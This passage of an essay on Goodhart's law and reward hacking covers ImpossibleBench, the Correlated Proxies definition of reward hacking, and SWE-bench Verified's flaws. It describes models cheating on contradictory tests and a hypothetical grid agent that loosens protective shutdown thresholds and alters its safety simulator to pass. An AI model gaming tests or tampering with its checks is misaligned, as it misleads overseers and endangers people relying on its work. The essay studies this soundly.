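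Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini designed *ImpossibleBench* (2026) to measure this kind of cheating. The benchmark gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. The pass rate then measures cheating, which an ordinary benchmark would count as skill. *ImpossibleBench* serves the same purpose as the outside checks that caught teachers cheating in Chicago.

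Campbell's second law may also apply. If developers use test results as a reward in training and do not notice when the model cheats on the tests, they reinforce the cheating. The model may then cheat on ordinary work too, which would make its programming worse as well as making the score less accurate.

### Is it only a badly specified reward?

A sceptic could say that if a system earns a high reward for bad behaviour, its designers wrote the wrong reward and should correct it, and that "Goodhart's law" is just a grand name for their mistake.

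The objection is right about some cases. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic has a bad reward from the start. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues argue similarly in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a fall in the true reward is not reward hacking if the proxy was never a good one. They consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive, and instead require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy makes the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

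By this definition, whether a reward is good depends on how much it is optimised. In the best-of-n table, the same reward model is useful for choosing from 150 answers but useless for choosing from 24 million. It is "badly specified" in both cases, so that description doesn't help a developer decide where to stop. The developer can use the fitted curves to make at least a rough estimate.

Designers also cannot always correct the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, describes a hypothetical programming agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing safety simulations. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but the paper argues that there are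 too many possible tricks to list in advance. This may not matter for a weak system, because it will find few tricks and the designers can fix each one. If a system finds them faster than people can, a correction may come too late.

SWE-bench Verified has both kinds of fault. Publishing the problems contaminated the benchmark, which mattered because people relied on the scores. Some of its tests also reject correct solutions, and they would have done so even if nobody had ever published a score.
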